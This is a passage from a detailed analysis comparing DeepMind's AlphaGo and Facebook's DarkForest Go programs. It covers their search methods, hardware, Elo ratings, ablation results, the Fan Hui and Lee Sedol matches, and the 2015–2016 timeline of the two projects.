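Giving the second-best move a high probability has no benefit without search, but it matters a great deal in a search because the bonus u is proportional to the prior. If the right move is the network's second choice and has a prior of 0.25, the search will try it early and often. With a prior of 0.01, its bonus is 25 times smaller, and the search may mostly explore the network's mistaken first choice. This explanation is plausible, but the team published no win rates for the two kinds of prior and no test of whether the spread of probabilities was the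 cause.

#### Keeping the processors busy

The networks are very slow compared with the rest of the search. The policy network takes about 3 milliseconds to choose a move, so a 200-move rollout would take 0.6 seconds if the network chose every move. The rollout policy takes 2 microseconds per move. It adds up learned scores for small patterns of stones around the previous move and the candidate move, and for a few hand-written features, such as whether a move saves stones from capture. It predicts only 24.2% of human moves but can play about 1,000 rollouts per second on each processor thread. When the stones around a point match a pattern already in the search tree, the rollout usually plays the move that the search selected there.

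Silver and colleagues put less hand-written Go knowledge into these rollouts than the best earlier programs contained, and relied on the value network to make up for the weaknesses of rollouts.

AlphaGo runs the search and rollouts on CPUs while GPUs evaluate the networks, and neither waits for the other. DarkForest's search, in contrast, waited for its network. AlphaGo adds the position after a move to the tree only once about 40 simulations have gone through that move, and it adjusts this threshold so that new positions arrive no faster than the GPUs can process them. Each new position starts with rough move probabilities from a pattern-based predictor, and the policy network's probabilities replace them when they are ready. Rollout results go into the averages immediately, and the value network's estimates follow later.

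Forty threads search the same tree at once. To keep them from all following the same path, each thread records three imaginary losses for every move on its path and removes them when its rollout ends. These losses temporarily worsen the moves' recorded results, so other threads tend to explore elsewhere.

The single-machine version ran on 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. The distributed version, which played Fan Hui, used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs spread over many machines. One machine stored the whole search tree and sent positions to the others for rollouts and network evaluations. Even so, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in that match than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov.

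### Strength against other programs

In the tournament at five seconds per move, single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go. The distributed version won every game against these programs and 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Distributed AlphaGo | 3140 |
| Single-machine AlphaGo | 2890 |
| Crazy Stone | 1929 |
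| Zen | 1888 |

A lead of 961 Elo points over Crazy Stone corresponds to winning about 99.6% of games, which is too one-sided to measure well, so Silver and colleagues also gave the other programs four handicap stones. Single-machine AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. AlphaGo, as White, kept its 7.5 points of komi in these games because its value network had learned only from games with that komi. This made the handicap slightly smaller than usual, worth three free moves instead of three and a half.

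On KGS, darkfmcts3 ranked one dan below Crazy Stone, so single-machine AlphaGo probably led DarkForest by at least as much as it led Crazy Stone, although KGS ranks are only a rough guide.

AlphaGo's strength relative to professionals is much less certain than its strength relative to other programs. To put the ratings on a scale that includes people, the team fixed Fan Hui's rating at 2908, his published rating at the time, and added his ten games against AlphaGo to the results. AlphaGo won eight of them. Its 232-point lead over Fan corresponds to an expected score of about 79%, close to the actual result. But by a standard statistical calculation, eight wins in ten are compatible with anything from about equal strength to a lead of nearly 500 points.

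### The match against Fan Hui

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, had won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015. He played AlphaGo in London from 5 to 9 October 2015, with one formal and one informal game each day. In the formal games, each player had an hour, followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. A player who moves within 30 seconds keeps the period. The informal games had only the overtime periods. Fan chose these conditions and agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

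AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal ones 3–2. It won the first formal game by 2.5 points, and Fan resigned the other four. He won the informal games on the first and last days.

The referee was Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who describes the formal games in the British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016). His account draws on a discussion with Fan and with Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Some of the games were closer than the score suggests:

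- In the second game, AlphaGo made a mistake in a long corner sequence, and Fan missed the move that would have punished it.
- In the third, AlphaGo gave up a very large corner for too little in return. Fan then attacked too ambitiously when a simple move should have won the game, and he left a group without a safe way to live.
- In the fifth, Fan wasted a move at a critical moment when AlphaGo was threatening to break through his wall.

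Fan thought he would do better with more time. AlphaGo played quickly, so he had less time to think during its turns. In the first game, he used up his hour and reached his last overtime period, while AlphaGo used about 45 minutes. The results do not support his view, since both his wins came in the faster games, though five games of each kind are too few to settle it. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* (2016), Fan gives a different explanation for his losses. He says that people tire, feel pressure and sometimes make very big mistakes, while the program was so stable that "it seems like a wall".

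The match showed that AlphaGo could beat a professional without a handicap, which no program had done before on a full-sized board, but it was still unclear how AlphaGo would do against the best players. Manning, who had lost to the program by about 17 points before the match, was not convinced that it played at a professional level. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on the games for the British Go Journal, thought it was stronger than Fan but doubted that it could compete with the world's top players. According to the University of Toronto, other professionals who studied the games gave it a 5% to 10% chance of winning each game against Lee Sedol.

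### The match against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo beat Lee, a 9p who had won 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. The professionals' low estimates may still have been accurate for the October games, because the program changed a great deal in the five months between. Silver and colleagues described the changes in their 2017 paper. The team now trained the value network on fast games that the complete AlphaGo, including its search, played against itself. These games were better than those the policy network could play alone, and the team repeated the process several times, using each improved AlphaGo to produce new games. The networks were also larger, with 256 filters per layer, and trained for longer. During the match, they ran on 48 tensor processing units, chips Google designed for neural networks, which evaluated positions faster than the earlier GPUs.

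In a later tournament, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee was rated 3739, 595 points above the version that beat Fan (3144). That gap is more than half of single-machine AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone in October, so the result against Lee is a poor measure of AlphaGo's strength when Facebook presented DarkForest.

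## Did the two teams reach their designs independently?

The two teams reached their designs only partly independently. Both started from the same published DeepMind network and then developed it separately. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui when Facebook published DarkForest, but DeepMind kept the result secret for two more months, so Facebook could not have copied AlphaGo's design.

### The order of events

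| Date | Facebook | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | | Maddison and colleagues publish their network |
| 2015 | Work on DarkForest begins | |
| 31 August 2015 | darkforest starts to play on KGS | |
| 5–9 October 2015 | | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui in private |
| 21 October 2015 | | Hassabis hints at a surprise about Go |
| 3 November 2015 | News of the Go project reaches other Go programmers | |
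| 19 November 2015 | Tian and Zhu publish the first version of their paper | |
| 20 November 2015 | | The press picks up Hassabis's hint |
| 10 January 2016 | darkfmcts3 comes third in the KGS tournament | |
| 26 January 2016, late evening in California | Mark Zuckerberg posts about the project | |
| 27 January 2016 | | DeepMind announces AlphaGo |

DeepMind started first. In December 2014, Maddison and colleagues wrote that their overall aim was a strong Go program, and they had already combined their network with a search. Facebook's project began in 2015. Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wrote in January 2016 that the team had built its program in the past six months, which would put most of the work after July 2015.

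DeepMind revealed almost nothing until the end. Twelve days after the match, Hassabis spoke to Dario De Toffoli, an old opponent from the Mind Sports Olympiad, a multi-game tournament. When De Toffoli suggested that there might be a surprise about Go, Hassabis replied that there would be "quite a big surprise" in a few months, but he did not mention a match or describe a method (De Toffoli, 2015, *Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli*). On 20 November, the technology site Re/code reported the remark as a hint that DeepMind had cracked the game. The British Go Association's *Go is the Game Machines Can’t Beat* quotes the Re/code article.

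Facebook worked more openly. Its bot had played on KGS since August, though other Go programmers apparently did not know who had built it. On 3 November, Petr Baudiš, one of Pachi's programmers, told a computer Go mailing list that Facebook was publicising a Go project, and asked how strong the program was. Nick Wedd, another list member, guessed the same day that the program was the bot playing as darkforest and darkfores1. Coulom (2015) confirmed the guess on 23 November in *Facebook Go AI* and sent the list the abstract of Tian and Zhu's paper.

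Working from public information, Anders Kierulf, who develops the Go software SmartGo, guessed in *Go at Facebook* (Kierulf, 2015) on 25 November that Google, like Facebook, would concentrate on predicting moves with a convolutional network. He doubted that this would be enough, because Go requires deep lookahead and the network was slow. A search could play about 3,000 rollouts in the time the network took to evaluate one position. He thought that Zen and Crazy Stone were not under threat while Google and Facebook looked for general solutions instead of methods specific to Go.

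AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui more than six weeks earlier. Kierulf was right that DeepMind had trained a network to predict moves, which was easy to foresee from the 2014 papers, but he did not anticipate a network that could judge positions.

### The rival announcements of January 2016

Zuckerberg posted about the project late on Tuesday 26 January in California, when it was already Wednesday morning in London. According to Inverse's *Google's A.I. Beats Facebook in Race to Win at the Ancient Game*, Google's announcement followed about twelve hours later.

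The British Go Association's *Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go* reproduces his post. Zuckerberg wrote that scientists had tried for 20 years to teach computers to win at Go and that "we're getting close". He said Facebook's program could move in as little as 0.1 seconds and was as good as earlier systems that had taken years to build. The speed fits only the bots without search, since darkfmcts3 took 13 seconds per move on KGS. Those bots had overtaken Pachi but were still well below Zen and Crazy Stone. Zuckerberg also wrote that the search modelled every possible move, but darkfmcts3 considered only the three or five that its network rated highest.

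DeepMind published its paper in *Nature* that Wednesday, and Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result on Google's research blog in a post titled *AlphaGo*. They presented it as the next step after games that computers had already mastered, including noughts and crosses in 1952, chess in 1997 and Atari video games in 2014.

Reporters suspected that Facebook had known about DeepMind's announcement in advance. Popular Science's *An Ancient Board Game Sparks New Rivalry Between Google and Facebook* called the timing of Zuckerberg's post suspicious. In the Guardian's *No Go*, a columnist writing as HAL 90210 (2016) accused Zuckerberg of trying to upstage DeepMind. Business Insider wrote in *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook* that it understood Facebook may have heard about the announcement and rushed out an updated version of its paper, with several typos.

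The timing suggests that Facebook may have known about the January announcement in advance, but it also had a new result to report, because darkfmcts3 had come third in the KGS tournament on 10 January. Even if it did know, the news could have affected only when and how it publicised DarkForest, since Tian and Zhu had already described their network and search in November.

The coverage also blurred the difference between the programs. Popular Science contrasted Google's two networks with Facebook's addition of Monte Carlo tree search to its network, but AlphaGo used tree search too. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, told the magazine the program was still in development and the team would look at adding other types of deep learning. According to Business Insider, Tian had spoken to Wired in December of a "friendly rivalry" with DeepMind.

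### What Facebook took from DeepMind

Tian and Zhu say in their abstract that DarkForest extends the idea in the two 2014 papers. They took a lot from Maddison and colleagues in particular. Both networks have twelve convolutional layers that keep the full grid, and both take the age of the stones as an input. DarkForest also reuses the nine planes for player rank, which Maddison and colleagues had called a "minor innovation", and the plan of using the network's predictions to guide MCTS.

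Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and Silver, who wrote the 2014 paper, all later co-wrote the AlphaGo paper. The core that the two programs share therefore passed from DeepMind to Facebook through an ordinary publication. Detlef Schmicker, another Go programmer, also used it and released a trained network on the mailing list in April 2015, four months after the two papers appeared. Tian and Zhu tested darkforest against his network, and darkforest won 199 of 200 games.

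Beyond this core, the teams developed their programs separately. DarkForest has no value network, its search uses the policy network's probabilities only to select candidate moves, and it waits for that network's output before expanding a position. A team that knew how AlphaGo worked would be unlikely to have made all of these choices.

DeepMind could have watched darkforest play from 31 August, five weeks before AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, but games reveal little about how a program works. Tian and Zhu published their design 41 days after the last game of that match. Their main new idea, predicting three moves instead of one, does not appear in AlphaGo.

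Silver and colleagues probably submitted their paper after the match against Fan Hui ended on 9 October but before DarkForest was published on 19 November, which would explain why they do not cite it. They give Clark and Storkey's 44.4% as the best policy network accuracy from any other research group "at date of submission", but Tian and Zhu's network reached 57.1%. DeepMind could still have added a reference before January, so its absence does not show that the team had not read Tian and Zhu's paper by then. The program that beat Fan Hui was already finished when DarkForest was published.

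The similarity of the two policy networks is thus poor evidence that two laboratories tend to invent the same thing at the same time. It is better evidence of how quickly a capable team can improve on a published method, since Facebook went from DeepMind's paper to a better network in less than a year.

### A clearer case of simultaneous discovery

The two papers of December 2014 are a better example of independent invention. Maddison and colleagues state in a footnote that they learned of Clark and Storkey's work only after doing their own research, and that the Edinburgh team had "independently adopted a similar approach". The dates support them, because the papers appeared ten days apart, too short a time to train a large network, test it against several programs and write up the results.

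Their designs also differ in ways that copying would not explain. Clark and Storkey left out the previous moves, while Maddison and colleagues included the last five turns. The teams also handled the board's symmetry differently, partly because of their hardware. Clark and Storkey estimated that training on rotated and mirrored copies of every position would take almost a month instead of four days, so they built the symmetry into the filters. DeepMind's team had 50 graphics processors, which was enough computing power to train on the copies.

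Maddison and colleagues also tried symmetrical filters, an idea that both teams could have found in Go research from the 1990s. Accuracy rose from 43.3% to 44.3% in a network with three layers but barely changed in one with six, going from 49.6% to 49.4%. Clark and Storkey had measured a gain of 1.8 points in their small test network. The two teams had separately found that the technique helps small networks, but only Maddison and colleagues, who had more hardware, could see the benefit disappear in larger ones.

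The coincidence had common causes. Deep convolutional networks had transformed image recognition since 2012, so a deep network for Go was an obvious thing to try. Graphics processors had made such networks practical to train, and large collections of game records were available to anyone. Both teams also knew Sutskever and Nair's two-layer network from 2008. Clark and Storkey borrowed its way of representing the board, and Sutskever was on the other team.

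The next step was almost as obvious, because both papers pointed to it. Clark and Storkey reported that more layers and filters nearly always improved accuracy and that computing time was their main limit. Maddison and colleagues found that their ten-layer network was only half a percentage point less accurate on new positions than on its training positions, and concluded that there was room to improve. Clark and Storkey also outlined a program that would use learned patterns to discard most moves and look ahead only at the rest, which is close to how darkfmcts3 works.

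### Where AlphaGo's ingredients came from

DeepMind's program also relied on older work, much of which Silver and colleagues cite. Two ways of using a policy in MCTS already existed, and the two teams chose different ones. In 2007, Coulom used Crazy Stone's patterns to narrow its search to the most probable moves, and DarkForest's filter works on the same principle. In 2011, Rosin published a rule for choosing among options using a predictor's estimate of each one, made before any trials. AlphaGo's bonus, u, is a variant of this rule, with the policy network as the predictor.

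The rule that trained the self-play policy network comes from a general learning algorithm that Williams published in 1992. The imaginary losses that steer AlphaGo's search threads toward different moves also came from earlier research on parallel search.

Earlier researchers had also trained neural networks to evaluate positions. In 1994, Tesauro described a program that trained such a network through self-play and learned to play backgammon better than any person. Schraudolph and colleagues tried a similar approach in Go the same year, and Enzenberger developed it further in 2003. According to Silver and colleagues, these earlier convolutional Go networks reached only weak kyu level, and only on small boards.

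MCTS programs had also used value functions, but simple ones. A value function is any rule that estimates the result from a position, and most earlier research on learning one through self-play used a weighted sum:

v(s) = φ(s) · θ

Here φ(s) is a list of features of the position s, such as which small patterns of stones it contains, and θ is a list of learned weights, one for each feature. The function multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. This is very fast, but each feature contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the board looks like. A wall of stones can be valuable when it faces open space and nearly useless when it faces a living enemy group. A weighted sum cannot represent that difference unless someone supplies a separate feature for the combination of the wall and what it faces. A deep network can learn such combinations from examples.

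In 2007, Gelly and Silver used a function of this kind to give each new position in the search tree a starting value. Suppose the function estimates a 60% chance of winning and the program counts that estimate as ten simulations. The position then enters the tree with six wins out of ten, and later rollouts gradually outweigh the estimate. In AlphaGo, by contrast, the value network's estimates keep half the weight however many rollouts the search plays.

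This second use descends from *truncated rollouts*, which Tesauro and Galperin used in backgammon in 1996 and Sheppard in Scrabble in 2002. A program plays a simulated game for some moves, stops before the end, and uses a value function in place of the final result. For this estimate, AlphaGo plays no simulated moves and applies its value network directly to the position at the edge of the tree. It then averages the estimate with the result of a full rollout. Lanctot and colleagues had already combined rollouts with another form of evaluation in 2014.

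A deep value network strong enough for Go on the full board had no working precedent. In the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, DeepMind describes AlphaGo's network as the first strong function for evaluating positions, something "previously thought impossible". DeepMind had an interest in saying so, but the other programs support the claim. Zen, Crazy Stone, Pachi and DarkForest all relied on rollouts to judge positions, even though their programmers knew that rollouts were often wrong. Maddison and colleagues had also reported in 2014 that many researchers thought it impossible to learn such a function for Go.

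The new step was making the value network work, which required a way to stop it from memorising the results of its training games. No second team is known to have solved this problem at about the same time, whereas with move prediction in 2014 a second team did. This is weak evidence that the value network was unusually hard to discover, because DeepMind published its solution less than four months after the match, which left other teams little time to find it independently.

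Several researchers behind the earlier work also worked on AlphaGo. Silver had written the 2007 paper with Gelly, Lanctot joined the AlphaGo team after working on combining evaluations in 2014, and Thore Graepel had helped develop a system for predicting Go moves in 2006. Any team could read these papers, and Tian and Zhu cite some of them, but DeepMind could also ask the people who had written them what had worked and what had failed.

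### What Facebook planned to add

Tian and Zhu ended their first paper with ideas for future work, two of which are close to methods DeepMind used. They wrote this before DeepMind published anything about AlphaGo, so they must have reached these ideas separately.

Tian and Zhu proposed training the network on the results of its own searches. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.5 and move B a probability of 0.2, but after thousands of simulations, the search ranks B higher. Training would then raise the probability of B in similar positions, and the next search would start from a better guess. They suggested training on every position along the best line of play the search found, so that each search would provide more examples. They also considered changing the weights while a search was still running.

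In October 2015, AlphaGo's policy network learned from the final results of self-play games rather than from search, which can provide a separate correction for each position. Facebook's plan went further in this respect than the program that beat Fan Hui, and DeepMind later used the same principle in AlphaGo Zero.

The other proposal was to train two models together with an *actor-critic* method, a known technique in reinforcement learning. One model, the actor, predicts the next move, and the other, the critic, evaluates the current position. If a game goes better than the critic's estimate, training makes the actor's moves more probable. DeepMind had used its value network in a similar way on its second pass through training.

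A critic for Go is the same thing as a value network, so Facebook's researchers had thought of AlphaGo's most novel component by November 2015. But they mentioned it in only one sentence, with no training data, experiment or plan for preventing the network from memorising game results, while DeepMind already had a working value network.

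## How much of AlphaGo's lead came from the value network, the search and the playing hardware?

By DeepMind's own ratings, the value network added about 470 Elo points to single-machine AlphaGo, roughly half its lead over programs of DarkForest's strength. Most of the other half probably came from better search and rollouts, since the two policy networks were about equally good and DarkForest used more GPUs. Running AlphaGo on many machines for the match against Fan Hui added another 250 points. All these figures are rough. Neither company published a game between the two programs, and the value network looks less important in AlphaGo's games against other teams' programs.

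### The policy networks were about equally good

DarkForest's network predicted human moves slightly more accurately than the one AlphaGo used in matches (57.1% against 55.4%, on different test games), and it may also have played better without search. Darkfores2 won 90% of its games against Fuego at 100,000 simulations per move in Tian and Zhu's tests, while AlphaGo's human-trained network won 65% in Silver and colleagues' tournament. The teams used different versions of Fuego, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Tian considers DarkForest's network about as good as AlphaGo's self-play network, although the self-play network had a higher win rate against Pachi. None of these comparisons suggests a difference between the networks large enough to explain AlphaGo's lead.

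### What each part of AlphaGo was worth

Silver and colleagues removed parts of AlphaGo to see how much weaker it became, a test called an ablation. Every version had five seconds per move on the same single machine.

| Version | Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | yes | yes | yes | 2890 |
| No value network | yes | no | yes | 2416 |
| No rollouts | yes | yes | no | 2177 |
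| No policy network | no | yes | yes | 2077 |
| Value network only | no | yes | no | 1655 |
| Policy network only, without search | yes | no | no | 1517 |
| Rollouts only | no | no | yes | 1457 |

The versions of AlphaGo that search without a policy network take their prior move probabilities from the pattern-based predictor that the full program uses until the policy network's output is ready.

How much a part is worth depends on what the program already has. Starting from the version with only rollouts, there are two ways to build complete AlphaGo:

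| Order | Gain from the policy network | Gain from the value network |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network first | 959 | 474 |
| Value network first | 813 | 620 |
| Average | 886 | 547 |

The policy and value networks each add 146 points less when the other is already present, probably because they partly do the same job. The policy network steers the search away from bad moves, and the value network gives those moves low scores once the search has tried them. For the comparison with DarkForest, the relevant gain is the 474 points from adding a value network to a program that has a policy network, because DarkForest already had one.

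Complete AlphaGo ran its policy network on two GPUs and its value network on six, while the version without a value network used all eight for the policy network. The 474 points are therefore the gain from using six GPUs for a value network instead of using them to run the policy network faster.

Tian described the value network as icing on the cake, noting that AlphaGo was stronger when it judged positions by rollouts alone (a rating of 2416) than by the value network alone (2177). The large gain came from using both. Tian suspected that the value network mattered most early in the game, when the position is still quiet, and that rollouts mattered most in complicated fights.

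DeepMind's later work partly supports this. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team tuned the program's settings automatically. They replaced the equal average of the value network and rollout estimates with a weighting that could change during the game. The best version gave the value network more weight in the opening and less towards the end, when few moves remain and rollouts become accurate. As AlphaGo developed, tuning shifted more and more weight to the value network, and the team eventually dropped rollouts. The ablation therefore shows the contribution of the value network's first version, which was smaller than the network's contribution later.

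#### Games against other programs

The ratings probably exaggerate the value network's contribution. They depend heavily on games between versions of AlphaGo, and the complete version won 95% of its games against the one without a value network. The two versions shared a policy network and a rollout policy, so they tended to have the same weaknesses, and a version that corrected some of them could win nearly every game. Those corrections would probably help less against an unrelated program with different weaknesses.

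The games in which Crazy Stone and Zen had four handicap stones offer a check. Complete AlphaGo won 77% of those games against Crazy Stone, which corresponds to a lead of 210 Elo points. Without the value network it won 53%, a lead of 21 points, so the value network was worth 189 points against this opponent. The same calculation for the other parts gives:

| Missing part | Loss according to the ratings | Loss against Crazy Stone | Loss against Zen |
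|---|---|---|---|
| Value network | 474 | 189 | 192 |
| Rollouts | 713 | 556 | 506 |
| Policy network | 813 | 511 | 631 |

Every part contributes less against these opponents, but the value network's contribution shrinks most, to less than one amateur rank. Each figure in the last two columns is uncertain by about 100 points or more, which is too little to explain the value network's drop from 474. The handicap may explain some of the drop, because the value network learned from games without handicap stones and may have judged these positions less accurately. Its contribution against an unrelated opponent in an even game could be anywhere between the two estimates.

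*SAI* (2019), a paper on a program for 9-by-9 Go, also notes that ratings from matches between a new network and its predecessor are thought to be inflated. Tian makes a similar point about DeepMind's rating of about 4500 for the version that played Lee Sedol. The rating came entirely from games between versions of AlphaGo, which may all have shared weaknesses that none of them could exploit. A program with that rating should have beaten Lee 5–0, but AlphaGo won 4–1.

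A single rating also cannot describe circular results, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, found such a circle in the AlphaGo results. The version with only a value network won 70% of its games against the policy network without search. The policy network won every game against Zen, and Zen won 60% against the value-network version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner for two of the three pairs. Two of these results come from very few games, so the circle may be chance. Another mismatch matters more here. The version without a value network won 61% of its games against the version without rollouts, but the ratings imply that it should have won 80%.

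### AlphaGo without its value network was still much stronger than DarkForest

The version of AlphaGo without a value network had the same main parts as darkfmcts3: a policy network, MCTS and rollouts. It won 98% of its games against both Crazy Stone and Zen. Tian and Zhu describe darkfmcts3 as on a par with those programs, and its KGS rank was one below theirs.

Without its value network, AlphaGo was rated 2416, which was 487 Elo points above Crazy Stone and 528 above Zen. If darkfmcts3 was as strong as those two programs, this version of AlphaGo was about 500 points stronger than darkfmcts3. If darkfmcts3 was a full rank weaker than them, the gap was about 730 points. The handicap games also suggest a gap of several ranks, since AlphaGo without a value network could give Crazy Stone four stones and win about half its games. This fits Tian's estimate that single-machine AlphaGo would have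 been a 7d to 8d amateur without a value network, compared with 5d for darkfmcts3.

| | darkfmcts3 | AlphaGo without a value network |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | 384 filters per layer | 192 filters per layer |
| Moves the search considers | Top 3 for the first 140 moves of the game, then top 5 | All legal moves, weighted by their priors |
| When the network evaluates a position | At once, while the search waits | After about 40 simulations, while the search continues |
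| Rollouts | Rules modelled on Pachi's | Learned patterns and a few hand-written features |
| Simulations per second | About 5,800 | Up to about 40,000 |
| Time per move | 13 seconds | 5 seconds |
| CPUs | 1 | 48 |
| GPUs | 44 | 8 |

The figure of 40,000 rollouts per second assumes that each of AlphaGo's 40 threads ran at the 1,000 per second that Silver and colleagues report for an empty board, so the real speed was probably lower.

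The comparison has two weaknesses, which affect the estimate in opposite directions. Zen ran on only 8 CPUs in DeepMind's tournament, while the Zen that beat DarkForest in January 2016 ran on 64 processor cores. DarkForest may therefore have matched a stronger Zen than the one AlphaGo beat, which would make the gap smaller than 500 points. But darkfmcts3 had more than twice as long per move, so the gap would probably have been larger with equal time.

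### Why AlphaGo's search was better

#### Priors instead of a cut-off

DarkForest's search used the policy network only to choose which moves to consider, and then treated them all alike. The final version of Tian and Zhu's paper shows how much depended on the number of moves it kept. With 1,000 simulations per move and the darkfores2 network, the results were:

| Moves considered | Wins against darkfores2 without search | Wins against Pachi (10,000 simulations) |
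|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 62.8% | 95.2% |
| Up to 5 | 68.4% | 97.6% |
| Up to 3 | 79.2% | 99.2% |

Considering fewer moves in each position gave better results because the search could look further ahead along each one, but it also made the search more likely to miss an important move. Keeping only two moves worked even better against the network alone but worse on KGS, where people could exploit the moves it left out. Forcing the search to consider at least two moves in every position made it far weaker, presumably because it then wasted simulations on a bad alternative whenever the network was almost certain of its first choice.

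AlphaGo avoided this trade-off because its priors guided the search without excluding any move. Neither team tested DarkForest's cut-off against AlphaGo's priors in the same program, so it is unclear how many points the difference was worth.

#### Waiting for the network

An experiment with a third program shows how much playing strength a program can lose by waiting for its network. In *Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Graf and Platzner (2016) added a twelve-layer policy network to their Go program Abakus, which used one GPU. They tried several ways of deciding when the network should evaluate a position, and played 512 games with each against Pachi. Abakus had one second per move, and Pachi had seven handicap stones. The numbers below are Abakus's Elo lead over Pachi under these conditions.

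| When the network evaluates a position | The search waits | The search continues |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 57 | 124 |
| After 8 simulations | 123 | 175 |
| After 32 simulations | 128 | 160 |

In the first setting, which Graf and Platzner identify as DarkForest's method, the search waits for the network at every new position. This setting was the weakest in the table, 118 points behind the best. AlphaGo's method was closer to the settings in the right-hand column, though it also delayed adding new positions to the tree. Most of the benefit came from using the network only for positions that the search had already visited several times. Another version of Abakus did this by adding positions to the tree only after 32 simulations, and it led Pachi by 166 points even though its search waited for the network.

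The experiment also confirms how valuable a policy network is. With the same number of rollouts, networks of this depth added 615 to 696 points to Abakus, which already had a good pattern-based move predictor. This is less than the 813 to 959 points that a policy network added to AlphaGo, but more than the 474 points that AlphaGo gained when a value network was added to its policy network.

Waiting may have had a different effect on DarkForest, which had 44 GPUs. To keep them busy, darkfmcts3 ran 2,048 search threads at once, so each thread ran only about 37 of the 75,000 simulations for a move. A simulation cannot use the results of others that are still running, so many probably explored moves that a less parallel search would have abandoned. Tian and Zhu also added a random amount of up to 0.05 to each move's win rate, to keep threads from queuing at the same position. They found that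 this greatly sped up the search, but it also meant that the search sometimes selected a move with a slightly lower win rate.

#### Better rollouts

AlphaGo's rollouts were probably better too. With neither network, AlphaGo won 78% of its games against Pachi, though having three times as many CPUs may have helped. DarkForest used a simplified version of Pachi's rollout rules, and Tian and Zhu found that the full set worked slightly better. Tian rated AlphaGo without networks at about 3d and noted that a conventional program usually took years of work to reach that level.

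In early 2016, Tian tried to reproduce AlphaGo's rollouts from DeepMind's paper by adding a fast move predictor to DarkForest. Like AlphaGo's, it used games from the Tygem server. It was more accurate than AlphaGo's predictor (about 30% against 24.2%) but about three times slower, and DarkForest as a whole did not reach AlphaGo's level.

Tian concluded that accuracy is a poor measure of a rollout policy, because the policy has to settle each group correctly but does not need to play well across the whole board. DeepMind had published how many patterns its rollout policy used but few details about them, and Tian could not tell whether DeepMind had added special rules for difficult fights. The rollout policy was therefore hard to copy even after publication.

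### Bugs and tuning

DarkForest's search changed considerably between the first version of the paper, in November 2015, and the final one. Both versions report win rates against Pachi at 10,000 simulations per move:

| | darkforest | darkfores1 | darkfores2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulations, first version | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| 1,000 simulations, final version (top 5 moves) | 88% | 94% | 98% |
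| 5,000 simulations, first version | 94% | 91% | 95.5% |
| 5,000 simulations, final version (top 5 moves) | 98% | 99.6% | 100% |

In the first version, a short search lowered darkfores2's win rate from 94% to 80%. After Tian and Zhu fixed several bugs, the same amount of search raised it to 98%, so the earlier drop more likely came from bugs than from poor judgement of the whole board.

The rise from 80% to 98% against Pachi is a gain of about 400 Elo points. The gain is still about 270 points with the final paper's least favourable setting, which considers up to 20 moves. Fixing the program may therefore have added about as much as the value network added to AlphaGo, although other settings may also have changed. The improvement was much smaller against darkfores2 without search, where the win rate went from 62.5% to between 63% and 79%, depending on the number of moves considered.

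DeepMind gained a similar amount from tuning. At first the team varied one setting at a time and played 1,000 games for each value, which took 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs. Chen and colleagues replaced this with *Bayesian optimisation*, which builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the win rate and uses it to choose the most promising combination to test next. Each test then needed only 50 games. In two rounds before the match against Lee Sedol, tuning the search settings added 94 and 103 Elo points. The best values were very different from those the team had found by hand, because many settings depended on each other and could not be optimised one at a time.

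These gains came on top of changes to the program itself, and the team passed the new settings on to each later version. Chen and colleagues do not say how much of this work they had done by October 2015, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the version that beat Fan Hui. Facebook AI Research says only that it might have tuned the competition version of DarkForest extensively.

### How much the playing hardware mattered

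Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo on different hardware, at two seconds per move:

| Version | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| Single machine | 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| Single machine | 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| Single machine | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| Distributed | 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| Distributed | 764 | 112 | 3079 |
| Distributed (played Fan Hui) | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
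| Distributed | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

Going from one GPU to eight added 709 points, 557 of them from the second GPU. Silver and colleagues do not explain why the second GPU helped so much. With only one, the policy and value networks had to share it, which may have made both too slow to help the search much. The version that played Fan Hui had about 25 times as many CPUs and 22 times as many GPUs as the single machine, and was 250 points stronger.

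The way DarkForest combined its search with its network was probably a greater limit than its hardware. A shortage of GPUs cannot explain why it was weaker than single-machine AlphaGo, because darkfmcts3 had 44 of them. It had far fewer CPUs, which run the rollouts, but when Silver and colleagues cut AlphaGo from 40 search threads to 16, its rating fell by only 112 points, and by 225 with 8 threads. DarkForest also didn't make full use of the CPUs it had. Without the network, its basic search could run 16,000 rollouts per second, as many per thread as AlphaGo's, but darkfmcts3 ran only about 5,800.

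If darkfmcts3 was about as strong as Crazy Stone and Zen, DeepMind's ratings divide its distance from the AlphaGo that played Fan Hui as follows:

| Source of the lead | Elo points |
|---|---|
| Search, rollouts, tuning and more CPUs | about 500 |
| Value network | 474 |
| Distributed hardware | 250 |
| Total | about 1,220 |

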